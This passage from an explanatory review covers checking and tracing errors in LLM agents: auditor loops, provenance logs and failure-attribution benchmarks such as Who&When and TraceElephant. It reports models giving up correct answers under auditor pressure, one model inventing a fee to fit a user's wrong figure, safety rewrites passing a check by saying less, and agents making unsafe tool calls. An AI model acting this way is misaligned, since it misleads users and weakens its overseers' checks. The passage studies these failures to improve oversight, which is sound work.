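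In his main comparison, a single agent built a game-making program whose game did not respond to input. The full system produced a playable game at more than 20 times the cost. This is only one example, and the full system also had a planner that expanded the one-sentence request into 16 features, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluator was no longer needed for tasks the model already handled reliably, though it still helped with harder ones. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* similarly warns that parts of a harness reflect assumptions about a model's weaknesses and can become outdated as models improve.

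### An auditor that does not know the answer

*RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) tested auditors without an answer key, as evaluators in real use have none. Its auditor is a model that judges only whether the reasoning steps support the conclusion. In the first experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer to each of 500 school mathematics problems. On one problem, Llama 3.3 70B calculated that 20 + 25 = 45 and then answered 50 to match the suggestion. The auditor pointed out the contradiction, and Llama changed its answer to 45.

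Over all 500 problems, the suggestions lowered Llama's accuracy from 96.2% to 90.2%, and the audit raised it to 96.6%. But in the published example, the auditor also told the model not to give priority to outside hints, which may have been enough by itself. The study did not compare the audit with a plain second attempt.

The results were worse on 1,000 questions about cause and effect. The auditor detected 77% to 91% of the errors, depending on the model, but about half of the detected errors remained after revision. The models also changed 21% to 32% of their right answers. Only Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly improved, by 9.7 and 8.0 points.

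The tone of the criticism affected the results, but not in a consistent direction. On the causal questions, an authoritative auditor made GPT-3.5 abandon right answers 14.8 percentage points more often than a polite one did, and did not help it correct more wrong answers. On the mathematics problems, firmness helped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 95.4% without an audit, 98.0% after a firm one and 94.4% after a polite one.

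Tone may not be the cause of that last difference, since an auditor that introduces a false idea can do harm in any tone. In a published example, the polite auditor repeated the user's wrong figure and suggested that Claude had overlooked a fee. Claude then invented the fee and gave up its correct answer.

Chang and Geng also had two judges, GPT-4o and the stronger GPT-5.2, assess the same responses. According to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned 17.1% of its right answers under criticism, and the audit produced a net gain of 30 answers. According to GPT-5.2, Claude abandoned 33.3%, and the audit produced a net loss of 11. Chang and Geng conclude that the weaker judge had missed the damage.

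### What does passing an evaluator mean?

The choice of judge also matters for Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, who report one of the largest improvements for a loop that evaluates, rewrites and re-evaluates. Their evaluator scores an answer from 0 to 10 on eight criteria, including safety, reliability, privacy and transparency. Of 4,276 answers from four commercial models, 426 scored below 7.0 overall. Verma and colleagues tried three ways of improving those 426, with up to three attempts each:

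| Method | Reached the threshold, all eight criteria | Reached it, five "fixable" criteria | Usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the answer and retry without feedback | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 |
| Same model revises with feedback | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 |
| Safety-tuned model rewrites with feedback | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 |

"Convergence" here means reaching the threshold. The same evaluation system flags the answer, supplies the feedback for the rewrite and scores the result. A convergence rate of 96.9% therefore means that the rewrites met this system's threshold. No people checked whether they were better. SAVeR has the same weakness.

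The headline comparison of 96.9% with 49.1% involves both a different rewriting model and explicit instructions to satisfy all eight criteria, so the effect of feedback is clearer when the same model revises. In that case, feedback raised convergence by 11.2 points on all eight criteria and by 6.8 points on the five that Verma and colleagues consider fixable.

A separate judge, GPT-5.2, rated how useful the answers were. The strongest method lowered the usefulness rating from 4.70 to 3.65, a drop of 22.3%. A rewrite can pass a safety check partly by saying less, and the convergence rate wouldn't reflect that loss of usefulness. Revision by the same model preserved usefulness, but it failed to bring 169 answers up to the threshold, and 21 of those ended up worse than before.

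Another of their experiments used a more independent measure, based on 400 scenarios, labelled by three people, in which an agent might make an unsafe tool call. Without a check, 10.6% of runs ended in an unsafe call. Evaluating each call before execution lowered this to 7.7%, and also letting the agent revise its plan lowered it to 7.1%, with no measurable loss of completed tasks. The combined reduction is statistically significant, but the additional benefit of revising the plan is not. Checking only the agent's text resulted in 8.1%, which is too close to 7.7% to establish a difference.

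### When the author and the checker share an error

Adding more judges helps less when their errors are correlated. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* notes that averaging the verdicts of *N* agents would ideally divide the variance of their errors by *N*. That assumes independent errors. If the errors of every pair of judges have a correlation of ρ, the variance falls only to ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N* of its original value. With a correlation of 0.5, three judges reduce it by a third instead of two-thirds, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than half. Averaging also cannot remove a mistake that every judge makes every time.

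Choosing a checker from a different model family may lower the correlation, but models from different companies learn from much of the same public text and can acquire the same misconceptions. In RAudit's causal experiment, 51 cases stayed wrong under every form of audit with every model. The models wrote well-ordered reasoning that led to the same biased conclusion. An auditor that checks only whether the steps support the conclusion would find no error in that reasoning. If two models both accept the undated rate of 1.05, they can both calculate correctly and agree on 1,302 dollars, and only a rate from outside the file will show that both are wrong.

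## What must be logged to trace an error to its source?

Suppose an investigator compares the ledger entry of 1,302 dollars with a bank's published rate and finds that the entry is wrong. To find out why, the investigator needs a name for each item that went into the entry and a record of what each one came from. A full transcript probably contains the outdated rate, but without those names and that record, the investigator has to read all of it and guess which number the agent used.

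### Identifiers and parent links

Each identifier in a log answers a different question:

| Identifier | Question it answers | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Which attempt at the task produced this output? | Today's run, not yesterday's failed one |
| Step | At what point in the run did this happen? | Step 3, the multiplication |
| Parent step | Which earlier step led directly to this one? | Step 3, for the ledger entry in step 4 |
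| Agent | Who took the step, if several agents share the work? | The bookkeeper, or a helper that only fetches rates |
| Tool call | Which request returned this result? | The lookup that returned 1.05 |
| Evidence item | What did the agent receive, and from where? | The rate file as it stood at that moment |
| Output file | Which version of which file did the run change? | The ledger after the new entry |
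| Model and prompt version | What would someone have to run to repeat the step? | The model release and that day's instructions |

Developers can easily neglect to log the agent's instructions. If they later change those instructions, nobody can properly reproduce an earlier mistake without the text the agent was using at the time.

With identifiers alone, a log is a list of events in time order. If each item also records the identifiers of its parents (the items it came from), the log becomes a graph. An item can come only from earlier ones, so the graph has no loops, and following the links backwards eventually leads to something that entered the run from outside.

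Here is a small log of the invoice run on 20 May. E stands for evidence, C for a claim and A for an action.

| Item | Content | Step | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | The supplier's invoice | 1 | none |
| C1 | The invoice is for 1,240 euros | 1 | E1 |
| E2 | 1.05 dollars to the euro, dated 3 March | 2 | none |
| C2 | The invoice comes to 1,302 dollars | 3 | C1, E2 |
| A1 | Ledger entry of 1,302 dollars | 4 | C2 |

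The investigator starts at A1 and finds that it matches C2, so the agent copied the figure correctly. C2 follows from its parents, because 1,240 times 1.05 is 1,302. C1 matches the invoice. That leaves E2, whose date is 11 weeks old. An error enters at an item that is wrong even though all its parents are right. E2 has no parents, so the fault lies in the rate file or in the choice to consult it. The search took four comparisons and would take the same four if the run had 200 other steps.

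The investigator can also follow the links forwards, from E2 to every other entry that the agent made with the same rate.

If the log lacked the link from C2 to E2, tracing back from A1 would lead to C2, C1 and the invoice, none of which is outdated. The investigator could still divide 1,302 by 1,240, get 1.05 and notice that E2 contains the same rate. That would make E2 the likely source but not the certain one, because the model might have taken 1.05 from its training data or from another invoice in its prompt. The order of events wouldn't settle the matter, since everything in steps 1 and 2 came before C2. The repair depends on which source the model used, because updating the rate file won't help if the model never used it. A forward search from E2 would also leave any invoice without a link to E2 off the list of entries to correct.

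Even this partial recovery is possible only because the arithmetic is easy to reverse. If the claim were "this supplier usually pays on time", we couldn't calculate which of the agent's 50 emails it came from.

Tsai describes this kind of loss in *Anchor Architecture*, calling an anchor that nobody created in time "non-reconstructible". The framework consists only of anchors and the directed relationships between them, which form a graph. The backward and forward searches are two of its five operations on that graph.

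The claim comes from a conceptual preprint and is too strong for the deleted link, where division made one source much more likely than the others. A weaker claim, that nobody can recover a missing link with certainty, is easier to defend. The time matters as much as the identifier. If the company overwrites its rate file every week and the log stores only the file's location, the investigator will find a correct rate there and miss the error. The harness has to save a copy of what the agent read.

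### OpenTelemetry and PROV

Developers can use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, instead of inventing their own identifiers for runs and steps. It gives each run a trace identifier and each operation within the run a span identifier. A span is the record of one operation, including its start and end times and normally the identifier of the span that started it. A program can use these identifiers to rebuild the run as a tree, with model calls and tool calls as branches.

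OpenTelemetry also has conventions for generative AI, which are agreed names for the fields that describe a model call, an agent or a tool. In its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a span's name consists of the operation and the requested model. Separate fields hold the requested model and the model that replied, which is useful because a developer may request a general model name that the provider later points at a newer release.

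These conventions are unfinished. OpenTelemetry's page on model calls and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* are both marked "Development", the least mature of three levels. The project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not officially released them there as of 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*).

A developer who adopts these conventions now should expect names to change. Version 1.37, for example, renamed the field for the model's provider (Greptime, 2026). A search written for the old field will miss newer runs, so the log should record which version of the conventions it follows. Later versions filled some gaps that matter for tracing errors. Version 1.40 added a span for retrieval, and version 1.41 requires a tool span's name to include the tool's name.

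A tree of spans can't fully represent the invoice log. A span has at most one parent, the operation that started it, but C2 has two parents, and both are pieces of information. The tree would show that the agent looked up a rate and then multiplied, but not that it used the rate in the multiplication. Developers can add links between spans beyond the parent-child ones, but those links also connect operations, so claims and evidence need their own identifiers.

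PROV, a model that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, fits this need better because it separates information from operations. It describes entities (such as the rate file), activities (such as the multiplication) and agents, PROV's term for the people, organisations or programs that bear responsibility. An activity uses entities and generates new ones, and one entity can derive from several others. Here, step 3 is an activity that used C1 and E2 and generated C2.

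An extension named PROV-AGENT adapts the model to prompts, responses, decisions and tool use. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, go further. Their June 2026 survey of 71 works proposes nine relations for agents' records. Seven build on PROV, and two, support and contradiction, are new, because PROV describes how an item came about and not whether its content agrees with anything else. The nine fall into four families:

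| Family | Relations | Invoice example | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | use, generate, update | Step 3 received E2 and produced C2 | Read the log |
| Content | derive | The figure in C2 is a conversion made with E2 | Compare the two contents |
| Cause | trigger, depend on | A different rate would have changed C2 | Run the step again with another rate |
| Justification | support, contradict, invalidate | The bank's rate of 1.10 contradicts E2 | Judge the contents, and for "invalidate" also their dates and authority |

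Logging cause and justification as separate relations helps prevent the common mistake of confusing them. The outdated rate caused the ledger entry but didn't justify it. Agents also sometimes cite a document that supports a claim but played no part in producing it. People need the cause to repair the agent and the justification to decide whether to accept the entry.

### Who can write the link?

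A harness can record some of these links without relying on the model. It assembles the input to step 3 and receives the output, so it can record that E2 went in and C2 came out. But the same input may contain the invoice, the agent's instructions and 40 other exchange rates, and the harness will record all of them as inputs to C2. This record is enough to rule out anything the model never received, but not to identify which rate the model used.

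The model can name its own sources. In the survey's terms, such a link is "declared". Wang and colleagues consider declared links the weakest because a model may cite a passage that it didn't use or that doesn't support the claim. Alternatively, a person or another model can infer the link afterwards.

To establish a causal link, the investigator should run an experiment that repeats step 3 with 1.10 in place of 1.05 in E2 and everything else unchanged. If the answer changes to 1,364 dollars, C2 depended on E2. Models don't always give the same answer to the same input, so the investigator should run both versions several times.

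A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the tool. Suppose the calculator accepts only identifiers, so the model has to request "C1 times E2" and the program fetches the two numbers. The harness can then record which rate went into the result. This works for calculations but not for a judgement that the model forms while reading.

The survey uses these distinctions to argue against logging in finer detail. A record of every token, or word fragment, the model writes would still not show what C2 depended on or whether the evidence justified it. Wang and colleagues would keep the log at the level of steps and instead put resources into making steps replayable and into a fixed procedure by which people judge whether evidence supports a claim. Replay requires the step's exact input, the model version and the settings, which is another reason to store them.

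This advice follows from the survey's definitions, and no experiment tests it, so how much a fuller log improves the chance of finding the faulty step remains to be measured. The survey found that none of the benchmarks in its catalogue evaluates the complete chain from evidence to outcome. It selected works by following citations from 15 starting points and rated them without an independent second rater, so such benchmarks may exist outside its catalogue.

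### VeriTrail

VeriTrail, a method from Microsoft Research, uses existing parent links to trace statements in tasks where models write a series of intermediate texts, for example by summarising each part of a novel, then summarising the summaries. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) divides traceability into provenance and error localization. Provenance means showing how a supported statement came from the source through the intermediate texts. Error localization means showing where an unsupported statement probably entered.

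The method needs an identifier for every text and a record of which texts the model received when it wrote each new one. A record of the order in which steps ran is not enough. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a link between two steps in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, means that one ran after the other, but not necessarily that it used the other's output.

VeriTrail starts from the final text and works backwards:

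1. A model extracts the separate factual claims from the final text.
2. For each claim, the program takes the texts that fed directly into the final one, splits them into sentences and numbers the sentences.
3. A model lists the numbers of the sentences that strongly imply the claim, or any part of it, is true or false. The program discards any number that doesn't exist.
4. A model decides whether this evidence fully supports the claim, does not fully support it or is inconclusive.
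5. The program moves back one level and repeats steps 2 to 4. If the verdict was "fully supported" or "inconclusive", it follows only the texts that supplied evidence. Otherwise it checks the inputs of every text it has just examined, in case the model overlooked something.
6. It stops at the source documents, or earlier if the claim has received a set number of "not fully supported" verdicts in a row.

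The numbering ensures that every sentence in the trail exists, but the model may still misjudge what a sentence implies. In one case, the model accepted that a character was eager to reunite with "her husband Harry" because the book showed her looking forward to seeing Harry.

In an example of provenance from Microsoft's *VeriTrail* post, a model answering questions about news articles wrote that there were legislative efforts in the US to address the high cost of diabetes supplies. VeriTrail traced the claim through three intermediate sentences to a quotation in an article about a North Carolina bill to cap insulin prices. It counted the claim as fully supported, but a reader who sees the trail also learns that the claim rests on one bill in one state.

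To locate an error, VeriTrail finds the last point at which the claim was fully supported. If a chapter summary supports a statement but the chapter itself doesn't, the error probably entered when the model wrote that summary. The invoice log example used the same rule, but checked correctness instead of support. Another claim in Microsoft's examples was that weak car sales in China were partly due to the difficulty of repairing electric-car batteries. Neither of the two levels before the final answer fully supported this claim, so VeriTrail placed the error in the final answer.

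Metropolitansky and Larson tested the method on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers about 1,479 news articles. People had judged whether the source supported each claim. The strongest of the other methods searched the source for the passages most similar to the claim and gave them to a model. These are the results with GPT-4o:

| Method | Unsupported claims caught (books / news) | Flags that were correct (books / news) |
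|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stops after one negative verdict | 86.5% / 89.8% | 44.1% / 55.1% |
| VeriTrail, stops after three in a row | 70.8% / 55.9% | 75.6% / 84.5% |
| Search for similar passages | 69.8% / 57.5% | 39.6% / 66.4% |

With the one-verdict setting, VeriTrail caught most of the unsupported claims, but more than half of its flags on the books were false alarms. Requiring three verdicts made the flags much more reliable, but VeriTrail then caught about as many unsupported claims as the simple search.

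The parent links explain only some of this advantage. When Metropolitansky and Larson kept the backward walk but used a similarity search to choose the evidence, the method still beat the plain search on the news articles, but its best result on the books was worse than the plain search's. Much of the improvement in detection therefore came from having a model select the sentences.

The links are necessary for locating errors, but the evidence that VeriTrail locates them correctly is weaker. The human judges assessed only the final claims and did not mark where each error had entered. Metropolitansky and Larson instead compared variants of VeriTrail and found that the variants attributed similar proportions of errors to each stage. For the books, 47% of the errors in correctly flagged claims were attributed to the third of four stages. The comparison does not show how often VeriTrail identifies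 the right stage, because two variants could produce the same percentage while choosing different stages for the same claims, or could share the same bias.

VeriTrail also treats the source documents as true. Given the invoice log, it would rate "the invoice comes to 1,302 dollars" as fully supported, because the invoice and rate file together imply it. Its trail would lead a reader to E2, but the reader would have to notice the date.

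Missing records, the problem that concerns Tsai, also caused trouble in this study. An earlier project had published summaries of the books and people's judgements of those summaries, but hadn't kept all the intermediate texts. Metropolitansky and Larson could not trace the summaries without those texts, so they generated new ones. Only 48% of the claims in the new summaries repeated statements that people had already judged faithful, so the researchers had to judge the rest by hand.

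### When the log shows where but not why

A complete log may trace an error to a step where the model received good information but still chose badly. Suppose the rate file lists 1.05 for 3 March and 1.10 for 20 May, and the agent wrongly picks the first. The links show that the error occurred when the agent chose the rate, but not why it chose 1.05. *Watson* (Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the limit of ordinary monitoring, which can show where and when a failure occurred but offers little insight into why.

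Asking the agent to explain its choices as it works may change what it does, because the request becomes part of its input. Watson therefore reconstructs the agent's reasoning afterwards, using a second copy of the same model set up in the same way. The copy receives the agent's input and output and fills in reasoning that could connect them. If the model can't fill in a gap between two fixed texts, the copy reasons from the original input, and Watson discards every attempt that ends in a different answer from the agent's.

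Watson generates several such explanations and tests them against the agent's behaviour. It hides one part of the original input at a time and measures how much the probabilities of the words in the agent's answer shift. A large shift means the hidden part had a strong influence. Another model then rejects explanations that neglect the influential parts or emphasize the unimportant ones.

If the explanation is that the agent took the first rate in the list, hiding that line should make an output of 1,302 dollars much less likely. The test would expose an explanation based on a line that had no influence. But it can't distinguish an agent that always takes the first rate from one that mistook 3 March for the current date, because both depend on the same line. An investigator could tell which happened by reversing the order of the list and running the step again.

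Rombaut and colleagues tested Watson on multiple-choice questions and with two coding agents, and report that the reconstructed reasoning helped both people and automatic procedures correct errors. The reconstruction is still a hypothesis about the agent's reasoning and should be logged as one. Watson is meant for models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. A reasoning model does write out reasoning that can be inspected, but that text does not prove what caused its answer.

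### Storage, privacy and the law

Full records become large mainly because an agent sends its whole growing prompt to the model at every step. Suppose each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens. A harness that saves the complete input every time stores 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million tokens. If it instead saves each piece of text once and lists the identifiers of the pieces in each input, it stores about 100,000 tokens plus the lists, or roughly 4% as much. Both methods allow an exact replay.

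Analysing the record can cost more than keeping it. With GPT-4o and the three-verdict setting, VeriTrail cost an average of $2.12 per claim on the news articles, against $2.41 for human judges. Answers contained 28 claims on average, so checking a whole answer cost about $59. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the one-verdict setting cost $0.14 per claim, or about $4 per answer. Tracing backwards saves a lot of work, because even the three-verdict setting examined only about 1% of the more than 100,000 texts behind each answer. A company could store the links for every run and pay for this analysis only when somebody disputes a result.

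Privacy is harder to reconcile with tracing. OpenObserve, a monitoring company, notes that debugging a bad response usually requires reading the prompt and reply, sensitive material that standard conventions don't capture by default. In the invoice run, that material includes the supplier's name, address and bank details.

One compromise is to keep identifiers, parent links, dates and versions in the general log, and to store the texts separately with restricted access and earlier deletion. After the texts are deleted, an investigator can still trace A1 to E2 and see that the rate was dated 3 March, but can no longer check whether the agent misread the invoice, because E1 is gone. Some developers store a hash instead of the text. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and it lets them confirm later that a copy is identical. But a hash protects a short value badly, because anyone can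 compute the hashes of all plausible invoice amounts and look for a match. A log also needs separate protection if somebody might alter it.

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that they can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify situations in which a system may present a risk, and to monitor it in use. Other articles require companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

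The duty does not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. From December 2027, Article 12 would apply to an agent that screens job applicants, but it will probably never apply to one that only enters invoices.

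Article 12 says what the log is for but, for most systems, doesn't list the fields it must contain, and it doesn't mention parent links. A recruitment agent's log could arguably comply with a list of timestamped events that shows when the agent rejected an applicant but not which line of the CV led to the decision.

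## How often can the faulty step be found from the log?

Someone has to read even a complete log to find the faulty step. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports that this often takes a developer several minutes or even tens of minutes per run. Researchers have therefore tried giving the job, which they call failure attribution, to language models. Given the log of a failed run, the model has to name the step responsible and the agent, or component, that took it. In published tests, the best methods usually name the right agent, but they name the exact step in only about a third to a half of failed runs from systems they were not trained on.

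### Which step counts as decisive?

Researchers define the decisive step, the one to be found, in different ways. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses a common definition, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In the invoice run, that is step 2, where the agent looked up the outdated rate.

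*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the earliest step after which no continuation of the run could succeed. Suppose an agent invents a fact at step 5 and a verifier fails to catch it at step 7. Under the first rule, the decisive step is step 5, because correcting it would have saved the run. Under the second, it is step 7, because the run could still have recovered until then.

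The choice of rule affects what a developer repairs. Changing the agent that acted at step 5 might prevent this invention, while improving the verifier might also catch inventions by other agents. Both repairs could be worthwhile, but a benchmark accepts only one answer.

Both rules also need some judgement. A language model might catch an error by luck at any point before the final answer, so failure is rarely strictly inevitable until then. Chen and colleagues therefore ask whether a later component was explicitly responsible for catching the error. Readers might also disagree about how to apply the first rule. If a run starts with a plan that doesn't mention the date of the exchange rate, one reader might call the plan the earliest error, and another might consider it a reasonable plan that the agent carried out badly.

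Some runs contain several errors, and correcting any one of them might not be enough. For these runs, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. In the paper's example, three agents had to find the missing character in a program in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. At step 8, a browsing agent returned incomplete definitions of the language's operators. At step 9, the orchestrator passed them on without checking them, and at step 12, an assistant made up a solution from them. The system answered "k", but the missing character was a backtick.

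Their method selects step 12 as the faulty step because a language model estimated that correcting step 8 or 9 would have helped but not been enough. The assistant might have found the answer with complete definitions from step 8, and only rerunning the task could show whether it would have.

### Who&When

Zhang, Yin and colleagues released Who&When, the first benchmark for failure attribution, in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs in which experts marked the decisive step and the agent responsible. Of these, 126 come from Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, and 58 from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team. The runs average about nine steps for Captain-Agent and about 52 for Magentic-One.

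Zhang and colleagues tried three prompts. The first gives a model the whole log at once. The second reveals one step at a time until the model flags an error. The third has the model repeatedly choose which half of the remaining log contains the error. With the whole-log prompt, GPT-4o originally identified the right agent in 51% to 54% of runs and the right step in about 13%, according to Chen and colleagues.

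Those step scores were close to chance. In a comparison by Liao and colleagues, picking a step at random was right 19.1% of the time on the short runs, compared with 15.9% to 17.8% for the three prompts. On the long runs, random picks scored 4.2% and the prompts 5.2% to 6.9%. The whole-log prompt was much better at naming the agent, scoring 60% on the short runs and 48% on the long ones, compared with 29% and 12% for random picks.

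Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not the input it received. Chen and colleagues examined all 184 cases and judged that in at least 21% of them, developers could not reliably identify the cause from such logs. In the invoice run, such a log would not show whether the rate file was out of date or the agent chose the wrong line in it.

### How much does a fuller record help?

Chen and colleagues built a second benchmark, TraceElephant, to measure the effect of this missing information. It contains 220 failed runs: 85 from Captain-Agent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent, a single agent that fixes software. The benchmark treats SWE-Agent's functions, such as planning and tool use, as separate components. A program placed between each system and its language model recorded every request and reply, so the log contains the full input to each step. The benchmark also includes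 a copy of each system that can be rerun, along with metadata such as its instructions, tools and code.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o could look up individual steps and already knew the correct answer to the task or, for software tasks, the test results. Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the record:

| Record available to GPT-4o | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
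| Without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

The paper's headline gain of 76% is relative. Step accuracy rose from 17% to 30%, a gain of 13 percentage points, or about 30 of the 220 runs. Even with the full record, GPT-4o named the wrong step in roughly 150 runs.

This is direct evidence that logging inputs helps to locate errors. It is weaker evidence about traceability anchors, because Chen and colleagues did not add or remove links between claims and their evidence. The annotators also used complete traces to decide on the correct labels, which might be part of the reason a model that sees the same information agrees with them more often.

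Having the correct answer also helped. Without it, GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.1% of runs and the right step in 26.1%. These figures are more relevant to a company that knows a customer complained but doesn't know what the agent should have done.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether rerunning part of the task would help find the faulty step. GPT-4o first proposed up to three suspect steps and described what each should have produced. The program then replayed the run up to a suspect step, changed that step's input to steer the agent away from the supposed mistake, and observed the next three steps. The suspicion was supported if those steps went as predicted. The replay stopped there, so it did not test whether the correction would have made the whole run succeed.

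Step accuracy was 33.3% with replay and 30.3% without it, and agent accuracy was 66.7% with replay and 65.9% without it. The published rates for each system correspond to 73 correctly named steps with replay and 67 without. A difference of six runs is too small to establish that replay helps, and preparing a system for exact replay takes a lot of work.

In Magentic-One, accuracy also depended on when the error occurred. The models found 8% of the decisive steps in the first third of a run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Early mistakes, such as a poor division of the task, may not have visible effects until much later. They were also the most common kind in Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, so in Magentic-One the models were worst at finding the most common errors. In Captain-Agent and SWE-Agent, accuracy did not differ in this way between early and late steps.

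### Do experts agree on the step?

Three experienced developers labelled the TraceElephant runs. Chen and colleagues measured their initial agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotators' alpha was 0.72 for which agent was at fault and 0.64 for which step. Two people picking at random from a log of 20 or 30 steps would nearly always differ, so if every mismatch counts equally, an alpha of 0.64 implies that pairs of annotators named different steps in roughly a third of the runs. The paper says the runs were divided evenly among the three annotators, so it is unclear how many runs the agreement figures cover.

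If two experts disagree in a third of runs, a model that perfectly imitated one would score only about 67% against the other. The best TraceElephant result is half that, so expert disagreement explains only part of the models' low scores.

The annotators discussed the uncertain cases until all three agreed, and later reviewed samples of one another's labels. This makes the labels more consistent, but it doesn't prove that correcting the chosen step would have made the run succeed. Liao and colleagues note that the Who&When labels also rely on expert judgement. A developer could test several candidate steps, but the main scores count only an exact match with the agreed step.

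### Searching for the cause

Researchers have since proposed many ways to improve on the original prompts. In RAFFLES, one model proposes which step is faulty, others evaluate the proposal, and the process repeats with a revised hypothesis. SDBL narrows the log to a likely range, then picks a step within it. ECHO combines several analyses by voting. Other methods build a graph of how steps depend on one another, or train a model specifically to find the faulty step.

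Liao and colleagues compared ten earlier methods with their own, EMFA, on Who&When. None of the methods received the correct answer to the task. This table shows how often some of them named the right step:

| Method | Main idea | 58 long runs | 126 short runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | None | 4.2% | 19.1% |
| Whole-log prompt | Read everything at once | 5.2% | 15.9% |
| ECHO | Vote among analyses | 26.8% | 27.2% |
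| SDBL | Narrow the range first | 27.8% | 39.7% |
| AgenTracer | Train a model on labelled failures | 20.7% | 37.3% |
| GraphTracer | Train a model on dependency graphs | 28.0% | 44.4% |
| CHIEF | Rank errors in a causal graph | 29.3% | 45.6% |
| EMFA | Trace how errors spread | 32.8% | 50.0% |

EMFA used GPT-4o. Liao and colleagues took some of the other scores from the original papers, so the scores don't all come from the same model.

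EMFA has a model trace the relevant information backwards from the step where the failure becomes visible. The model then goes forwards through the same steps and marks where an error enters, spreads, changes form or gets corrected. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeat an attempt without progress. Each search supplies up to two candidates, and the model chooses the one whose repair would most plausibly have prevented the failure.

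Step accuracy on the short runs fell from 50.0% to 33.3% without the loop search, and to 13.5%, below the score for random picks, without the search for spreading errors.

EMFA's lead over CHIEF is small. It correctly identified 19 faulty steps on the long runs, compared with CHIEF's 17, and about six more than CHIEF on the short ones. The lead may also depend on the model. When Liao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5 or GLM-4.7, EMFA scored 24.6% to 29.3% on the long runs and about 40% on the short ones. GPT-4o is much older than these models, so EMFA may do better with it because the prompts and rules happen to suit it.

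Wang and colleagues report similar scores for DCFA, which also builds a dependency graph. DCFA first has a model identify suspicious steps, connect them to others and propose a decisive step. A second stage examines the neighbouring steps in the graph. For each step *i*, a model predicts the outcome of a run in which everything up to step *i* is correct and everything after it is unchanged. DCFA credits step *i* with any improvement over the outcome predicted for step *i* − 1.

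With GPT-5 in the first stage, DCFA identified the faulty step in 47.6% of the short runs and 24.1% of the long ones. The best of the five other methods tested with GPT-5 reached 31.7% and 15.5%. DCFA uses the task's correct answer and EMFA does not, so their scores are not directly comparable. DCFA's second stage raised the average running time from about 32 seconds to 300 and added only 2.7 percentage points to its accuracy.

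Published scores for these methods have been hard to reproduce. Chen and colleagues left ECHO, AgenTracer, GraphTracer and another method called FAMAS out of their experiments because none had working public code and their reimplementations did not match the published results. Wang and colleagues' own version of ECHO averaged 16.7% across six models on the long runs, below the 26.8% in the table above.

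### Training a model to find the step

Human labels are expensive, so AgenTracer's developers generated their own training data. They replayed failed runs with corrections to find the faulty step, and planted faults at known steps in other runs. The published scores imply that the trained model named the right step in about 32% of the 184 Who&When runs. Jiang and colleagues measured 26.6% when they tested it.

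ASCon, a model with fewer than 10 million parameters, converts each step's text into a list of numbers and combines these with information about the steps before and after it and the agent that took it. On a test set from the collection built for AgenTracer, ASCon identified the faulty step in 63.3% of 790 runs, compared with 32.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro when prompted with the whole log. ASCon's accuracy fell to 20.1% on Who&When, without further training.

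This large drop suggests that ASCon learned patterns specific to the systems or labels in its training data. A company that runs the same agent every day might still benefit from such a model, but it would need labelled failures from that agent and would probably have to retrain the model whenever the agent changed.

On Who&When, ASCon was more useful as input to another model than on its own. When Jiang and colleagues added its estimated fault probabilities to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's prompt, step accuracy rose from 22.3% to 43.5%. That is slightly more than DeepSeek's and ASCon's separate scores added together, so DeepSeek must sometimes have picked a step that neither had ranked first. ASCon's probabilities may have narrowed the search even when its top choice was wrong. The gain was much smaller for other methods, at 3.3 points for SDBL and 3.8 for AgenTracer.

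Jiang and colleagues also tested whether better information about which steps depend on which would help ASCon. By default, ASCon links each step only to the next one. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro inferred the dependencies from the text, step accuracy fell by about 6 points on both programming and mathematics tasks, possibly because some inferred links were false. EMFA and DCFA also rely on links that models inferred in this way. A harness can record many of the links during the run, as the previous section describes, but none of these experiments tested how much recorded links would help.

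Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, avoid both labels and graphs. They compare a model that has gone through reinforcement learning with an earlier version of the same model. For each word fragment *a* that the agent wrote in situation *s*, the score is

score = β log(probability of *a* in the trained model / probability of *a* in the earlier model)

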